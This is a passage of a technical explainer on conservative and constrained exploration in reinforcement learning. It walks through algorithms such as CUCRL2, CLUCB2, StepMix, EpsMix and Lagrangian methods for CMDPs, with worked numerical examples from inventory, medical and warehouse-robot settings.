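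The objection is weaker when the baseline's reward does not vary, though few sales rules or treatments are that regular. Wu and colleagues do guarantee realised reward in one setting, where the baseline gives a fixed, known reward and no reward is negative, so nine baseline rounds do make up for one failed trial. They make no assumption there about how the other rewards arise, and their bound on the reward lost to the constraint is correspondingly higher, growing with $1/(\alpha\mu_b)^2$. *A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems* likewise assumes a known, constant baseline reward and applies its constraint to the actual sequence of rewards.

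Taking the expectation of both sides averages out chance. The left side is then the average over all possible runs, including those where different early data would have led the algorithm to choose different policies. This describes the aim well, but nobody can check it, because only one run actually happens. The system could estimate the other runs by simulating itself in a model of the environment, but the error of that estimate grows with time.

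The definition that Garcelon and colleagues keep takes the sequence of policies actually played as given, and averages only over the states and rewards those policies might have met:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{i=1}^{t} r_i \,\Big|\, s_1, \pi_1,\dots,\pi_t\right] \ge (1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{i=1}^{t} r_i \,\Big|\, s_1, \pi_b\right] \quad\text{for every } t$$

Here $s_1$ is the starting state, $\pi_1,\dots,\pi_t$ are the policies played and $\pi_b$ is the baseline. The condition counts the reward earned while a policy settles into its long-run behavior, does not penalize the algorithm for bad luck, and can be estimated from a single run. Since the choice of policies depends on random data, the algorithm can guarantee the condition only with high probability.

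Zonlex wanted the limit because it needs cash, which depends on actual revenue, but the guarantee covers only expected revenue. How much this matters depends on the number of decisions. If each decision earns 1 or 0 with equal chance, luck typically moves the total of 100 decisions by about 5 either way, as much as the entire shortfall that $\alpha = 0.1$ permits. Over 10,000 decisions, luck moves the total by about 50, while the permitted shortfall is 500. A limit on expected reward is therefore nearly the same as a limit on actual reward for a busy website, but not for a small clinic.

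### CUCRL2, step by step

To apply the condition, an algorithm has to relate a policy's gain to the reward it earns over a limited time, which also depends on the starting state. If a policy has gain $g$ and span $\mathrm{sp}$, the largest difference that the starting state can make to total reward, its expected reward over $t$ steps lies between $tg-\mathrm{sp}$ and $tg+\mathrm{sp}$. In the inventory problem that Garcelon and colleagues use as a test, the baseline has a gain of 0.565 and a span of 0.651, so its expected reward over 1,000 steps is between 564.3 and 565.7, whatever the starting stock.

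Their algorithm, CUCRL2, adds a safety check to an established method called UCRL2. It works in phases and runs one policy throughout each phase:

1. From all the data so far, including those from the baseline, it estimates rewards and transition probabilities and forms the set of all MDPs consistent with them.
2. It finds the policy with the highest gain in any MDP of that set. This is the proposal, and it is optimistic, as in UCB.
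3. It then computes the lowest gain that the proposed policy could have in any MDP of the set, together with a matching allowance for the starting state.
4. It adds up these cautious values over all past phases and the coming one, and compares the total with what the baseline would have earned.
5. If the total suffices, it runs the proposed policy for the phase. If not, it runs the baseline.

Leaving aside small errors of computation, the comparison in the fourth step has the form

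$$\sum_{j=1}^{k}\left(T_j\,\underline{g}_j - \mathrm{sp}_j\right) \ge (1-\alpha)\left(t\,g_b + \mathrm{sp}_b\right)$$

where $T_j$ is the length of phase $j$, $\underline{g}_j$ the cautious gain of the policy that ran in it, and $t$ the total number of steps.

UCRL2 ends a phase when the data for some state and action have doubled. Because the length of the phase is unknown in advance, the algorithm cannot calculate how much the proposed policy might lose. CUCRL2 therefore allows each phase to be at most one step longer than the previous one. If the proposed policy might lose ground relative to the required minimum, the algorithm assumes the longest possible phase. If the policy is sure to gain ground, the algorithm counts none of the gain in advance.

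The rule makes the loss predictable, but it also creates many short phases. A run of 70,000 steps needs more than 370 phases, and every change of policy adds another allowance for the starting state. These allowances are one reason the number of steps spent on the baseline can grow with $\sqrt{T}$, where $T$ is the total number of steps, whereas in bandits it hardly grows. Total regret is still of order $\sqrt{T}$, as it is for UCRL2 without the constraint, so four times as many steps double the total loss and halve the loss per step.

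The proof assumes that the baseline's gain and span are known. Garcelon and colleagues describe how to replace them with estimates, but concede that the result is very pessimistic. A more restrictive assumption is that the MDP is ergodic, which means in practice that the system, whatever policy it follows, can get from any state to any other in a finite expected time, so no mistake is permanent. This is plausible for most coupon campaigns and for a warehouse, where next month's order can correct this month's, but false for a patient who can die or a robot that can break. UCRL2 requires only that some policy leads back from each state. The conservative version requires more because it has to compute a lower bound on each policy's performance, and there is no useful bound for a policy that could get stuck. Whether a better method could avoid the assumption is an open question.

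The problem is simpler when decisions come in fixed-length episodes that all start in the same state, such as a standard course of treatment given to one patient after another. Each episode then resembles a single decision in a bandit problem, and the number of episodes that use the baseline policy grows only logarithmically.

In the inventory test, a manager decides at the start of each month how many items to order for a store that holds six. Demand is random, and both ordering and storage cost money. The baseline is a simple restocking rule with a target of four items. Its gain of 0.565 is about 94 per cent of the optimum, 0.603. Garcelon and colleagues ran each version for 70,000 steps and averaged the results over 100 runs. CUCRL2 followed the baseline at first, then mixed it with new policies, and finally behaved like UCRL2, changing sooner when $\alpha$ was larger. CUCRL2 never broke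 the constraint in the first 15,000 steps, while UCRL2 broke it a significant part of the time.

This is good evidence that the check works, but little evidence that it is quick. Even for a problem with a store of six items, 70,000 monthly decisions would take more than 5,800 years. The tested version also re-evaluated its past policies with the latest data, which improves the budget estimate, but the proof does not cover this step.

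### What the constraint costs

Some of this delay is unavoidable. In *A Reduction-Based Framework for Conservative Bandits and Reinforcement Learning*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2022) derive a minimum loss of reward that every conservative algorithm must incur in at least one environment.

Suppose the system has spent $t$ episodes on policies other than the baseline. Any learning algorithm, in some environment, loses at least about $\xi\sqrt{t}$ over those episodes compared with the best policy, where $\xi$ measures how hard the problem is. (For a bandit with $A$ actions, $\xi$ is about $\sqrt{A}$.) The constraint tolerates part of this loss. If the baseline is worth $V_b$ per episode and the best policy is worth $\Delta$ more, the required minimum lies $\alpha V_b+\Delta$ below the best policy. The exploratory episodes therefore fall short of the minimum by

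$$\xi\sqrt{t} - (\alpha V_b+\Delta)\,t$$

For small $t$ the first term is the larger, because early exploration loses more than the constraint allows. Later the second term overtakes it and exploration pays for itself. In between, the shortfall reaches a peak of $\xi^2/\big(4(\alpha V_b+\Delta)\big)$. Only the baseline can cover that, at $\alpha V_b$ per episode, and every episode spent on the baseline forgoes $\Delta$. Up to a constant factor, the regret is thus at least the larger of the ordinary $\xi\sqrt{T}$ and

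$$\frac{\xi^2\,\Delta}{\alpha V_b\,(\alpha V_b+\Delta)}$$

The second expression does not contain $T$, the length of the run, so the constraint reduces total reward by a fixed amount, mostly at the beginning. A system that runs long enough learns almost as well as one without the constraint.

With a baseline worth 0.5 and a best action worth 0.6, the fixed amount is about 13 per action when $\alpha$ is 0.1. It falls to 5 if the manager tolerates a 20 per cent loss and rises to 190 if the manager tolerates only 1 per cent. With four actions and $\alpha$ at 0.1, the total is 53, compared with a loss from ordinary learning of about 200 over 10,000 decisions and 2,000 over a million. These figures omit constant factors, so only their proportions mean much. If the baseline is nearly optimal, $\Delta$ is close to zero and using it loses almost no reward.

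A fixed overhead matters less when it is spread over more decisions. At a tolerance of 1 per cent, the same formula gives about 1,900 baseline episodes per action. A large retailer sends that many emails in moments, but a clinic that treats 200 patients a year would need nearly ten years for each alternative treatment.

Yang and colleagues also show that the minimum is attainable, using a method similar to BudgetFirst. Their method plays the baseline for a set number of episodes and then never again. Wu and colleagues built a reserve large enough for the whole planning period, but the shortfall peaks early, so a much smaller reserve suffices. Calculating that reserve requires knowing $\Delta$, the gap between the baseline and the best policy, which is still unknown. When $\Delta$ is unknown, a second algorithm checks a lower confidence bound before each episode, much as Conservative UCB does,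 and achieves the same rate.

For MDPs with fixed-length episodes, the new analysis shows that much of the reward apparently lost to the constraint in earlier work came from loose proofs. Its proven upper bound on that loss is smaller than the bound of Garcelon and colleagues by a factor of the number of states times the square of the episode length, which is 90,000 with 100 states and 30 steps per episode.

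### Is conservative exploration too cautious?

In practice, the algorithms often follow the baseline for a very long time before they try anything else, and a manager who waits months for the first experiment may reasonably give up. This delay is a practical problem, unlike loose bounds in the proofs, which do a business no harm.

In *Improved Algorithms for Conservative Exploration in Bandits*, Garcelon and colleagues tested whether the baseline constraint itself slows learning. They simulated ordinary UCB, Conservative UCB, and an "oracle" version of Conservative UCB that checked the same constraint using the true average rewards, which real systems don't know, instead of estimates. The oracle version had almost the same regret as ordinary UCB, while Conservative UCB had much more. The extra regret therefore came almost entirely from using estimates to check the constraint.

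In the running example, suppose a new action is worth 0.6 and the baseline is worth 0.5. With the simplest margin that Wu and colleagues propose, four alternatives and an error rate of one in 10,000, the action's lower bound stays at zero for about its first 140 trials. The algorithm must therefore play nine baseline rounds for each of these trials, or about 1,260 in all. But each trial actually added 0.15 to the budget, three times as much as a baseline round.

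One remedy is to estimate the reward already earned more accurately. Conservative UCB adds up a separate cautious estimate for each action, as if every action had been overestimated at once. But only the total of past rewards matters, and those rewards have already been observed. The improved algorithm, CLUCB2, subtracts a single margin for luck from the observed total, so errors in different directions cancel. If ten actions have been tried equally often, their separate margins add up to roughly three times the single margin. CLUCB2 needs a cautious estimate of an individual action's value only for the next action.

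CLUCB2 also considers more actions. When UCB's top-ranked action fails the constraint, Conservative UCB returns to the baseline, even though another action may meet the constraint and be informative. CLUCB2 chooses the most promising of all the actions that meet the constraint, provided it might be better than the baseline. Wu and colleagues had suggested taking the action with the highest lower bound instead, which is safe but tends to favour actions the system already has a lot of data on.

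Garcelon and colleagues compared the versions on 70 random problems with ten actions each, using the fourth best action as the baseline, $\alpha$ = 0.05 and a million decisions. They report results for the problem on which CLUCB2 had the smallest advantage. The single margin alone reduced regret there by 43 per cent, the wider choice of actions alone by 12 per cent, and the two together by more than 51 per cent. In the least favourable problem where actions share features, regret fell by 38 per cent, almost entirely because of the wider choice. The theoretical bound improves only by a constant, so the argument for CLUCB2 depends on such experiments.

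One experiment used real preferences from a collection of joke ratings. The algorithm had to learn a new user's taste among 40 jokes, starting from a baseline that always told the user's tenth favourite. With $\alpha$ at 0.01, CLUCB2 had less than half the regret of the earlier algorithm. The ratings came from real people, but the interaction was a simulation in which each user heard 100,000 jokes. Each joke was repeated 2,500 times on average, which would change a real user's taste.

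The other remedy is to relax the constraint so that it applies only at periodic checks, since few managers check revenue after every sale. The system can then explore first and make up any loss later, provided that playing the baseline until the next check would restore the required total. Suppose again that the baseline is worth 0.5 per decision and $\alpha$ is 0.1, with a check every 100 decisions. The system can begin with ten untried actions. If all ten earn nothing, 90 rounds of the baseline bring in 45, exactly 90 per cent of 50. Under the constant constraint, the system would have had to play the baseline nine times before its first trial. Both constraints allow the same number of failures per 100 decisions, but with periodic checks the system gets its evidence at the start and has no loss to make up if the new actions turn out well.

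As the time between checks grows, the proven loss from the constraint shrinks to zero. In simulations with ten actions, the gap between the conservative algorithm and ordinary UCB narrowed in the same way. The system needs the schedule of checks, or at least the shortest possible interval between them. If the manager may check at any moment, the system has to satisfy the constraint at every moment. Under the relaxed constraint, revenue may also drop to nothing for a while between checks, so Zonlex, which needs its cash every day, could not agree to it.

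### From tables to neural networks

CUCRL2 keeps a separate count for every state and action, so it cannot handle continuous states such as a robot's position and speed. *Conservative Exploration for Policy Optimization via Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (Daoudi, Formoso and colleagues, 2023) introduces COPTIMIST, an algorithm that searches directly among policies without a model of the environment. It uses importance weighting to estimate each policy's value from the episodes that all earlier policies produced. COPTIMIST proposes the policy with the highest optimistic estimate, then adds a cautious estimate of that policy's value to the cautious estimates for the policies already run. If the total stays above $1-\alpha$ times the baseline's total, it runs the proposed policy for one episode. Otherwise, it runs the baseline.

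For this to work, the policies must be similar enough that episodes from one are informative about the next. In live learning, the engineer can design the policies to overlap, whereas an organisation using past data is limited to whatever overlap the old rule left. If the policies overlap enough, the number of episodes run on the baseline grows only logarithmically, and the constraint does not change the rate at which the algorithm learns.

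On a small grid of 12 squares, neither COPTIMIST nor a version of Garcelon and colleagues' algorithm for fixed-length episodes ever broke the constraint. The older algorithm had less regret, as expected where counting is possible. On Mountain Car with continuous states and actions, where the older algorithm cannot run, COPTIMIST also met the constraint and did almost as well as its unconstrained counterpart, which learned faster but broke the constraint for a time. However, the constraint was loose, with $\alpha$ at 0.5. Daoudi and colleagues also capped the margins at a value they chose, because the theoretical margins can be too pessimistic, and the proof does not cover this capped version. With other caps, the algorithm still found the best solution but was so cautious that it needed more than 5,000 iterations.

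For larger problems, the method uses neural networks and has interchangeable components. Any learning algorithm can propose a policy. A second network, trained on all the stored data, predicts how much reward that policy would collect. A third component estimates the uncertainty of this prediction, either by retraining on resampled data or by training several networks and measuring how much they disagree. The system subtracts a multiple of this uncertainty from the prediction and uses the result to check the constraint as before.

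On CartPole, a standard task of balancing a pole on a moving cart, a conservative version of the DQN algorithm stayed close to the baseline and still reached the maximum reward. Ordinary DQN fell far below the baseline at the start. On two harder simulated robots, a running cheetah and a one-legged hopper, Daoudi and colleagues report safe behaviour "most of the time". To make the robots behave safely all the time, they had to set a stricter limit than the one they wanted to enforce, because networks of this kind tend to overestimate. Unexpectedly, the conservative system learned faster because the baseline's episodes were such useful training data.

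These results come from three runs per task and carry no guarantee. In practice, the margin is also hard to choose. Daoudi and colleagues subtracted five times the networks' disagreement for the cheetah but only the disagreement itself for the hopper, which needed more exploration to learn. An engineer can try several margins in a simulator to see which ones break the constraint, but in live use each wrong guess is a real breach.

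### A budget that never expires

The conservative budget can grow without limit. If $\alpha$ is 0.1, a system that has played the baseline 10,000 times and earned 0.5 each time has built up a surplus of 500. It could then take more than 1,100 actions in a row that earn nothing without breaking the constraint. The surplus grows faster once the system finds a better action. Because the budget keeps growing, the constraint reduces total reward little in the long run, but it also protects less over time. If customers' tastes change in the third year, the surplus from the first two can keep the constraint satisfied through a long slump.

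An organisation could limit how much surplus counts, but this would slow exploration. *Multi-Armed Bandits with Minimum Aggregated Revenue Constraints* (2025) measures violations using only the rounds in which the system's choices fall short of the required revenue, so surpluses in other rounds cannot offset them. A strategy that alternates between excessive caution and severe violations therefore scores badly, even though it would look acceptable on average. The analysis assumes that the shop knows how often each kind of customer arrives, which it can estimate by observing arrivals. Unlike conservative exploration, this approach penalises violations instead of ruling them out, so some customers still receive less than the required standard while the system learns.

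## Holding every episode near the baseline

Letting good results in earlier episodes offset poor results in later ones is hard to defend when each episode involves a different patient. Stradi, Marchesi and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints*, give the example of a self-driving car, for which avoiding a collision does not make up for an earlier crash.

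Some algorithms that guarantee only a safe average policy can be unsafe in half of all episodes, according to *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* (2024). In *Uniformly Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, Xu, Ma and colleagues (2023) observe that algorithms for the cumulative constraint explore for a whole episode at a time, so a single patient can bear the risk of an entire experiment.

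### A floor under every episode

Li, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Near-optimal Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning under Episode-wise Constraints*, set a fixed floor $\gamma$ somewhat below the baseline's expected reward and require that

$$\Pr\left(V^{\pi_k} \ge \gamma \ \text{ for every episode } k\right) \ge 1-\delta$$

where $\pi_k$ is the policy in episode $k$, $V^{\pi_k}$ its expected total reward over that episode, and $\delta$ the permitted probability of error. The distance from the baseline's value down to the floor, $\kappa = V_b - \gamma$, is the tolerance. With a baseline worth 0.8 and a floor of 0.7, the tolerance is 0.1 in the first episode and still 0.1 in the ten-thousandth. The algorithm needs to know the floor but not the baseline's exact value.

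Under this rule, a surplus from earlier episodes can't offset a later shortfall. Episode 1,001 must still reach 0.7 in expectation, however large the surplus from the first thousand. The system can carry over only information, so it has to make room for exploration within each episode by combining the baseline with something new.

### StepMix

The main algorithm of Li and colleagues, StepMix, prepares each episode as follows:

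1. It estimates the transition probabilities by counting what has happened so far.
2. It computes an optimistic policy, the one that would earn most if every uncertain estimate turned out favourably.
3. It builds a row of candidates between the baseline and the optimistic policy. Each candidate follows the baseline for a certain number of steps and the optimistic policy for the rest of the episode.
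4. It computes a lower confidence bound on the value of every candidate, and finds the one with the fewest baseline steps whose bound reaches the floor.
5. It mixes this candidate with the next bolder one, in such a proportion that the bound of the mixture equals the floor, and runs the mixture.

If the optimistic policy meets the performance minimum, StepMix runs it without mixing in the baseline policy. If no candidate meets the minimum, as is normal at the beginning, StepMix runs the baseline policy and collects more data.

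Take a treatment with three steps and a floor of 0.7. Suppose the lower bound is 0.78 for the baseline, 0.74 if the new policy takes over for the last step, 0.66 if it takes over for the last two, and 0.20 if it decides all three. The boldest candidate above the floor changes only the last step. The next one also changes the second step, and its share of the mixture is

$$\rho = \frac{0.74-0.70}{0.74-0.66} = \frac12$$

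So the algorithm follows the baseline at the first step, chooses randomly between the two policies at the second, and follows the new policy at the third. It tends to introduce new actions first at the end of an episode, in states the baseline has already reached many times, and then progressively earlier as its estimates improve.

With $S$ states, $A$ actions, $H$ steps per episode and $K$ episodes, the regret is at most of the order of

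$$\sqrt{H^3SAK} + H^3S^2A + H^3SA\,\Delta_0\left(\frac{1}{\kappa^2}+\frac{S}{\kappa}\right)$$

apart from logarithmic factors, where $\Delta_0$ is the amount by which the best policy exceeds the baseline. The first term is what the best unconstrained algorithms lose. The last is the price of the constraint, and it does not contain $K$.

The constraint adds a term because caution is needed only temporarily. A candidate that follows the baseline for some steps and the best policy afterwards has at least the baseline's value, so its true value is at least $\kappa$ above the floor. Once the estimation errors are well below $\kappa$, the lower bounds exceed the floor and StepMix runs the optimistic policy alone. The errors shrink with the square root of the amount of data, which is why the term contains $1/\kappa^2$.

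The proven bounds for algorithms that enforce general limits on harm, such as OptPess-LP and DOPE, multiply the growing term by $1/\kappa$, so a tolerance of 0.1 makes that term ten times larger however long the system runs. This is partly because the best permitted policy may lie exactly on a harm limit, where the algorithm must always remain cautious. Zuo and Stradi (2026) prove in *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* that some multiplication is unavoidable if rewards may change arbitrarily between episodes. Every algorithm that respects the harm limits in each episode then loses at least on the order of $\sqrt{K}/\rho$ in some environment, where $\rho$ now stands for the widest margin that any policy can keep below the limits.

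Li and colleagues say that their added term is within a constant factor of the proven minimum under the cumulative constraint. The factor does not depend on the number of episodes, but it is at least $(\kappa+\Delta_0)/\kappa$. If the best policy beats the baseline by 0.1, the factor is at least 2 with a tolerance of 0.1 and at least 11 with a tolerance of 0.01. Protecting each episode separately can therefore make the added term considerably larger when the tolerance is tight.

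The experiments used randomly generated problems with five states, five actions and three steps per episode. Over ten runs in each setting, StepMix converged to the best policy without breaking the constraint, though it took longer when the floor was higher. An unconstrained algorithm broke the constraint in the early episodes. On an even smaller problem, OptPess-LP never left the baseline. Experiments of this size can check the theory, but they don't show how well StepMix would work on a realistic task with thousands of states.

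### When the baseline exists only in records

A hospital may have records of past treatment but no written rule that reproduces them. For this case, Li and colleagues use pessimistic estimates to learn a policy from the records, then give it to StepMix as the baseline. Since this learned baseline may be worse than the behaviour in the records, they divide the tolerance in two. If past treatment was worth 0.8 and the floor is 0.7, there must be enough records to ensure that the learned policy is worth at least 0.75. The remaining 0.05 is available for exploration.

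The number of recorded episodes that the proof requires grows with $H^5SA$ divided by the square of that remaining tolerance. Doubling the length of a treatment multiplies this number by 32, and halving the tolerance multiplies it by four. In the experiment, which used three-step episodes, StepMix performed about as well as with a known baseline when given either 5,000 recorded episodes from one policy or 8,000 from a better one. The larger set gave a better start, but it also came from the better policy, so the improvement could be due to more data, better data or both.

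### A random draw before each episode

EpsMix, a simpler algorithm in the same paper, chooses at random between the baseline and the optimistic policy before each episode, then follows the chosen policy to the end. It sets the odds so that the floor holds on average over the draw. With a baseline worth 0.8, a floor of 0.7 and a new policy whose lower confidence bound is only 0.2, the probability $p$ of drawing the new policy must satisfy

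$$0.2\,p + 0.8\,(1-p) \ge 0.7, \qquad\text{so}\qquad p \le \frac{0.1}{0.6} = \frac16$$

EpsMix has the same proven guarantees as StepMix and learned slightly faster in the experiments. But when the draw selects the new policy, the patient receives that treatment for the whole episode, even though the data guarantee a value of only 0.2. Its true value may be far higher. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the selected policy may fall below the floor, and that the guarantee holds only when the randomness of the draw is taken into account.

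Among 600 patients, about 100 would receive the new treatment. A cumulative constraint with the same floor would permit the same number, since five baseline episodes gain 0.1 each and one trial may fall short by 0.5. But a cumulative budget could treat 500 patients conventionally and then expose the last 100 in a row, whereas the draw gives every patient the same one-in-six chance, and earlier successes never raise it. This is an improvement if a fair lottery is an acceptable way to share the risk, but it does little for anyone who believes that each patient is owed treatment close to the current standard.

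StepMix reduces this problem but does not remove it. Its two candidates differ at only one step, so tossing a coin at that step has the same effect as choosing between them before the episode. In the earlier example, half of the patients would in effect receive the bolder candidate, whose guaranteed value is 0.66. The shortfall is 0.04 instead of 0.5 because the candidates share all their other steps. It could be much larger if the step where they differ is critical.

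In *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Shu and colleagues (2026) apply a similar random draw to limits on harm and claim zero violation for every policy their algorithm runs. The algorithm has no data in the first episode, so the alternative to the known safe policy is to choose every action at random. Suppose an episode has ten steps that can each cause up to one unit of harm, the limit is three units, and the safe policy causes two. The algorithm then acts at random for the whole episode with a probability of one in eight, because even if random actions caused all ten units, the average harm would be $\tfrac78\times 2+\tfrac18\times 10 = 3$. They suggest a cautious rule-based controller as the safe policy for a self-driving car. If the numbers above applied to the car, it would have a one-in-eight chance of choosing its actions at random throughout its first journey.

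The new policy can run more often when the baseline lies further above the floor. In the earlier example, replacing the baseline with a policy whose guaranteed value is 0.95 would let the system draw the new policy one time in three instead of one time in six. Zuo and Stradi apply this idea to limits on harm. Their algorithm first searches for a policy with a wide safety margin, using the draw to stay within the limits during the search, and then adopts that policy as its baseline. An original baseline that barely complies therefore causes a one-off loss instead of slowing all later learning.

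An algorithm can also avoid the draw by running only policies that meet the limit on their own. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) generates a set of plausible models of the environment and requires a policy's expected harm to stay below a tightened limit in all of them. The method needs a prior model of known accuracy and at least one policy that is safe in every environment consistent with that model. A particular episode can still go badly by chance, because the limit applies to expected harm.

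### Ending exploration partway through an episode

Xu and colleagues limit what the system does in the states it actually meets. In every episode and at every step $t$, their constraint requires

$$\sum_{\tau=1}^{t}\max\left\{V_\tau^{\bar\pi}(s_\tau)-Q_\tau^{\bar\pi}(s_\tau,a_\tau),\,0\right\} \le \eta$$

with high probability. Here $V$ is the expected reward from the present state if the baseline $\bar\pi$ takes over at once, and $Q$ the expected reward if the system takes the action $a_\tau$ first and then hands over. The difference is the expected cost of one departure from the baseline, and $\eta$ is the allowance for the whole episode. An action better than the baseline's counts as zero, so a gain at one step cannot pay for a loss at another.

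The algorithm also updates the baseline after each episode, using all the data to choose the policy with the best pessimistic estimate. Once the data show that a treatment works well, the system must use that treatment or one only slightly worse. With a fixed baseline, a patient treated late in the trial could still receive care just above the original minimum.

Within an episode, the algorithm follows an optimistic policy and keeps a conservative running total of the performance lost by departing from the baseline. When the total exceeds $\eta/2$, half the allowance, the algorithm switches to the baseline. For example, if the allowance is 0.1 and the estimated losses are 0.02, 0.02 and 0.03, the algorithm explores for three steps and then switches because the total of 0.07 exceeds 0.05. The other half of the allowance covers the last departure, assuming that no single action reduces performance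 by more than $\eta/2$.

If exploration always began at the first step, however, the allowance would often run out before the system could learn about the later stages of a treatment. The algorithm therefore records the state in which it had to stop exploring. In the next episode it follows the baseline until it meets that state again, then resumes exploring. It repeats this until the exploratory pieces add up to one full episode, which Xu and colleagues call a meta-episode. This spreads the exploration over several patients instead of one.

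This slows learning at the start. In a simulated stock-control problem, the algorithm returned to the baseline so often that regret grew linearly at first, then levelled off as data accumulated. The method also needs to return to the recorded state. Xu and colleagues therefore assume that no mistake is permanent, as the proof for CUCRL2 does, and that every policy reaches any state within half an episode on average. Neither assumption holds when patients can die. The assumption about single actions also fits medicine poorly, because one wrong dose can do more harm than any reasonable allowance would permit.

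Xu and colleagues nevertheless tested the algorithm on two simulated medical tasks. The first was treating sepsis, a reaction to infection that can cause organ failure. The simulator, which other researchers had built from intensive-care records, has 750 patient states and 25 actions. Each action combines one of five dose levels of intravenous fluids with one of five dose levels of drugs that raise blood pressure. An episode lasts at most 20 steps and ends with a positive reward if the patient survives and a negative one if not. Each algorithm started with 500 randomly generated past episodes and then treated 50,000 simulated patients, in at least four runs per setting, with allowances between 0.078 and 0.119.

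The algorithm's regret levelled off at a rate similar to that of an unconstrained method and of the episodic algorithm of Garcelon and colleagues, which applies the cumulative constraint. The new algorithm satisfied the per-episode constraint "most of the time", which is weaker than its theoretical guarantee, but the other two broke it much more often. Xu and colleagues interpret each violation as a failed treatment or an adverse outcome. However, a violation means only that the expected costs of the chosen actions exceeded the allowance, so the patient may still have recovered.

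The theory also gives little idea of how fast such a system would learn. Xu and colleagues describe the penalty for imposing the constraint as a constant factor, which does not grow with the number of patients. But for a problem of this size and an allowance of 0.1, their formula gives a factor of more than a million.

The second task was HIV treatment. Every five days, the system measures six quantities in a simulated patient's body and chooses which of two types of drug to give, if any. An episode lasts 1,000 days, or 200 decisions, and the reward depends on immune cells, free virus and side effects. Because the measurements are continuous, the algorithm uses neural networks and accepts a state close to the recorded one. No proof covers this version. Training began with 10,000 random samples and continued for 1,000 episodes, and the results are averages over at least nine runs.

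| Method | Highest discounted return (millions) |
|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues, allowance 40 | 3.84 ± 0.04 |
| Xu and colleagues, allowance 60 | 3.72 ± 0.09 |
| Xu and colleagues, allowance 100 | 3.78 ± 0.03 |
| Conservative Q-learning, which always follows the cautious policy | 3.75 ± 0.09 |
| Ordinary Q-learning with random exploration | 3.82 ± 0.04 |

The new algorithm broke the constraint far less often than ordinary Q-learning and earned about as much. Its benefit over conservative Q-learning, which never explores and satisfies the constraint by definition, is less clear, because that method's return lies between the new algorithm's best and worst results. A larger allowance did not reliably produce a higher return. The table also records the highest return each method reached, which is weak evidence of how the average simulated patient fared during learning.

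## Limiting harm separately from reward

Setting a minimum reward for every episode does not prevent harm that the reward leaves out. Suppose a warehouse robot earns one point for each parcel it delivers. Its current controller takes a slow route, delivering six parcels a shift and hitting nothing. On a faster route, it would deliver ten parcels a shift and hit shelves twice, on average. The faster route earns more than any minimum based on the current controller, so an algorithm that limits only lost reward could choose it.

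An engineer could subtract a penalty for each bump, but would have to guess its size. At one point per bump, the fast route is still better, with a net eight points against the slow route's six. At three points per bump, the fast route nets only four, so the robot always takes the slow route. At exactly two points, the routes tie, and the penalty doesn't determine how often the robot should take each.

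*Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) reports the same sensitivity to the penalty coefficient in a simulated four-legged robot. The robot earned reward for running in a wide circle but had to stay inside a narrower safe region. With a coefficient of 1, it maximised reward but constantly left the safe region. With a coefficient of 5, it stayed safe but never learned to earn any reward.

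### Constrained Markov decision processes

The alternative is to state the limit directly. A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), the subject of a 1999 book by Eitan Altman, is an MDP with one or more costs alongside the reward. The task is to

$$\text{maximise } J(\pi) \quad\text{subject to}\quad J_{C_i}(\pi) \le d_i \ \text{ for } i=1,\dots,m$$

where $J(\pi)$ is the policy's expected total reward, $J_{C_i}(\pi)$ its expected total cost of type $i$, and $d_i$ the limit on that cost. The costs can be collisions, but also discomfort: Bura, HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues (2021), in *DOPE*, give the example of a self-driving car that must not brake or accelerate too often.

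If the warehouse allows one expected bump per shift, the best policy is to toss a coin between the routes. It delivers eight parcels on average and causes one bump. Neither route alone does as well within the limit, and Bura and colleagues note that a CMDP may have no optimal policy without such randomness. As with EpsMix's random draw, the limit holds only on average: the robot spends half its shifts on a route that causes twice the permitted number of bumps. (Rare large losses can hide behind an acceptable average in the same way, which matters most in finance.)

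The limit also makes the problem harder to solve. In an ordinary MDP, an algorithm can work backwards from the last step and find the best action in each state separately, but in a CMDP the harm allowed in one state depends on how much the policy causes in all the others. When the transition probabilities are known, linear programming can solve for all the states together by choosing how often each action should occur in each state. Total reward and total harm are both weighted sums of those frequencies.

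A performance constraint on each episode is a special case of a CMDP's cost limit, with negative reward as the cost. Requiring an expected reward of at least 0.7 is the same as capping the expected cost at −0.7. A baseline with an expected reward of 0.8 has an expected cost of −0.8, which is 0.1 below the cap. Li and colleagues, who designed StepMix for this case, describe it as a specific kind of CMDP. The cumulative constraint of conservative exploration fits the CMDP framework less well, because it applies to a whole series of policies, while a CMDP's limit applies to each policy by itself.

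### A price that follows the harm

The Lagrangian method goes back to penalties but lets an algorithm adjust their size. It sets a price $\lambda$ on each unit of cost and repeats four steps:

1. Improve the policy, counting each unit of cost as a loss of $\lambda$ points.
2. Run the policy and estimate its expected cost.
3. If the cost is above the limit, raise the price. If it is below, lower the price, though never below zero.
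4. Return to the first step with the new price.

The price after round $k$ is

$$\lambda_{k+1} = \max\{0,\ \lambda_k + \eta\,(J_C(\pi_k)-d)\}$$

where $\eta$ controls the size of the adjustment. In the warehouse, with a limit of one bump, a starting price of zero and $\eta$ at 0.6, the method proceeds as follows.

| Round | Price per bump | Fast route, net points | Slow route, net points | Route taken | Expected bumps |
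|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 10 | 6 | Fast | 2 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 8.8 | 6 | Fast | 2 |
| 3 | 1.2 | 7.6 | 6 | Fast | 2 |
| 4 | 1.8 | 6.4 | 6 | Fast | 2 |
| 5 | 2.4 | 5.2 | 6 | Slow | 0 |
| 6 | 1.8 | 6.4 | 6 | Fast | 2 |

From the fourth round on, the robot alternates between the routes indefinitely. Its average settles at exactly one bump, but it breaks the limit in the first four rounds and in every second round after that. Smaller adjustments prolong the early violations. With $\eta$ at 0.06, the robot takes the fast route 34 times before the penalty is high enough to make it switch. A real learning system changes its policy gradually and can mix routes, so its swings are usually milder, but the penalty still rises only after the harm has happened.

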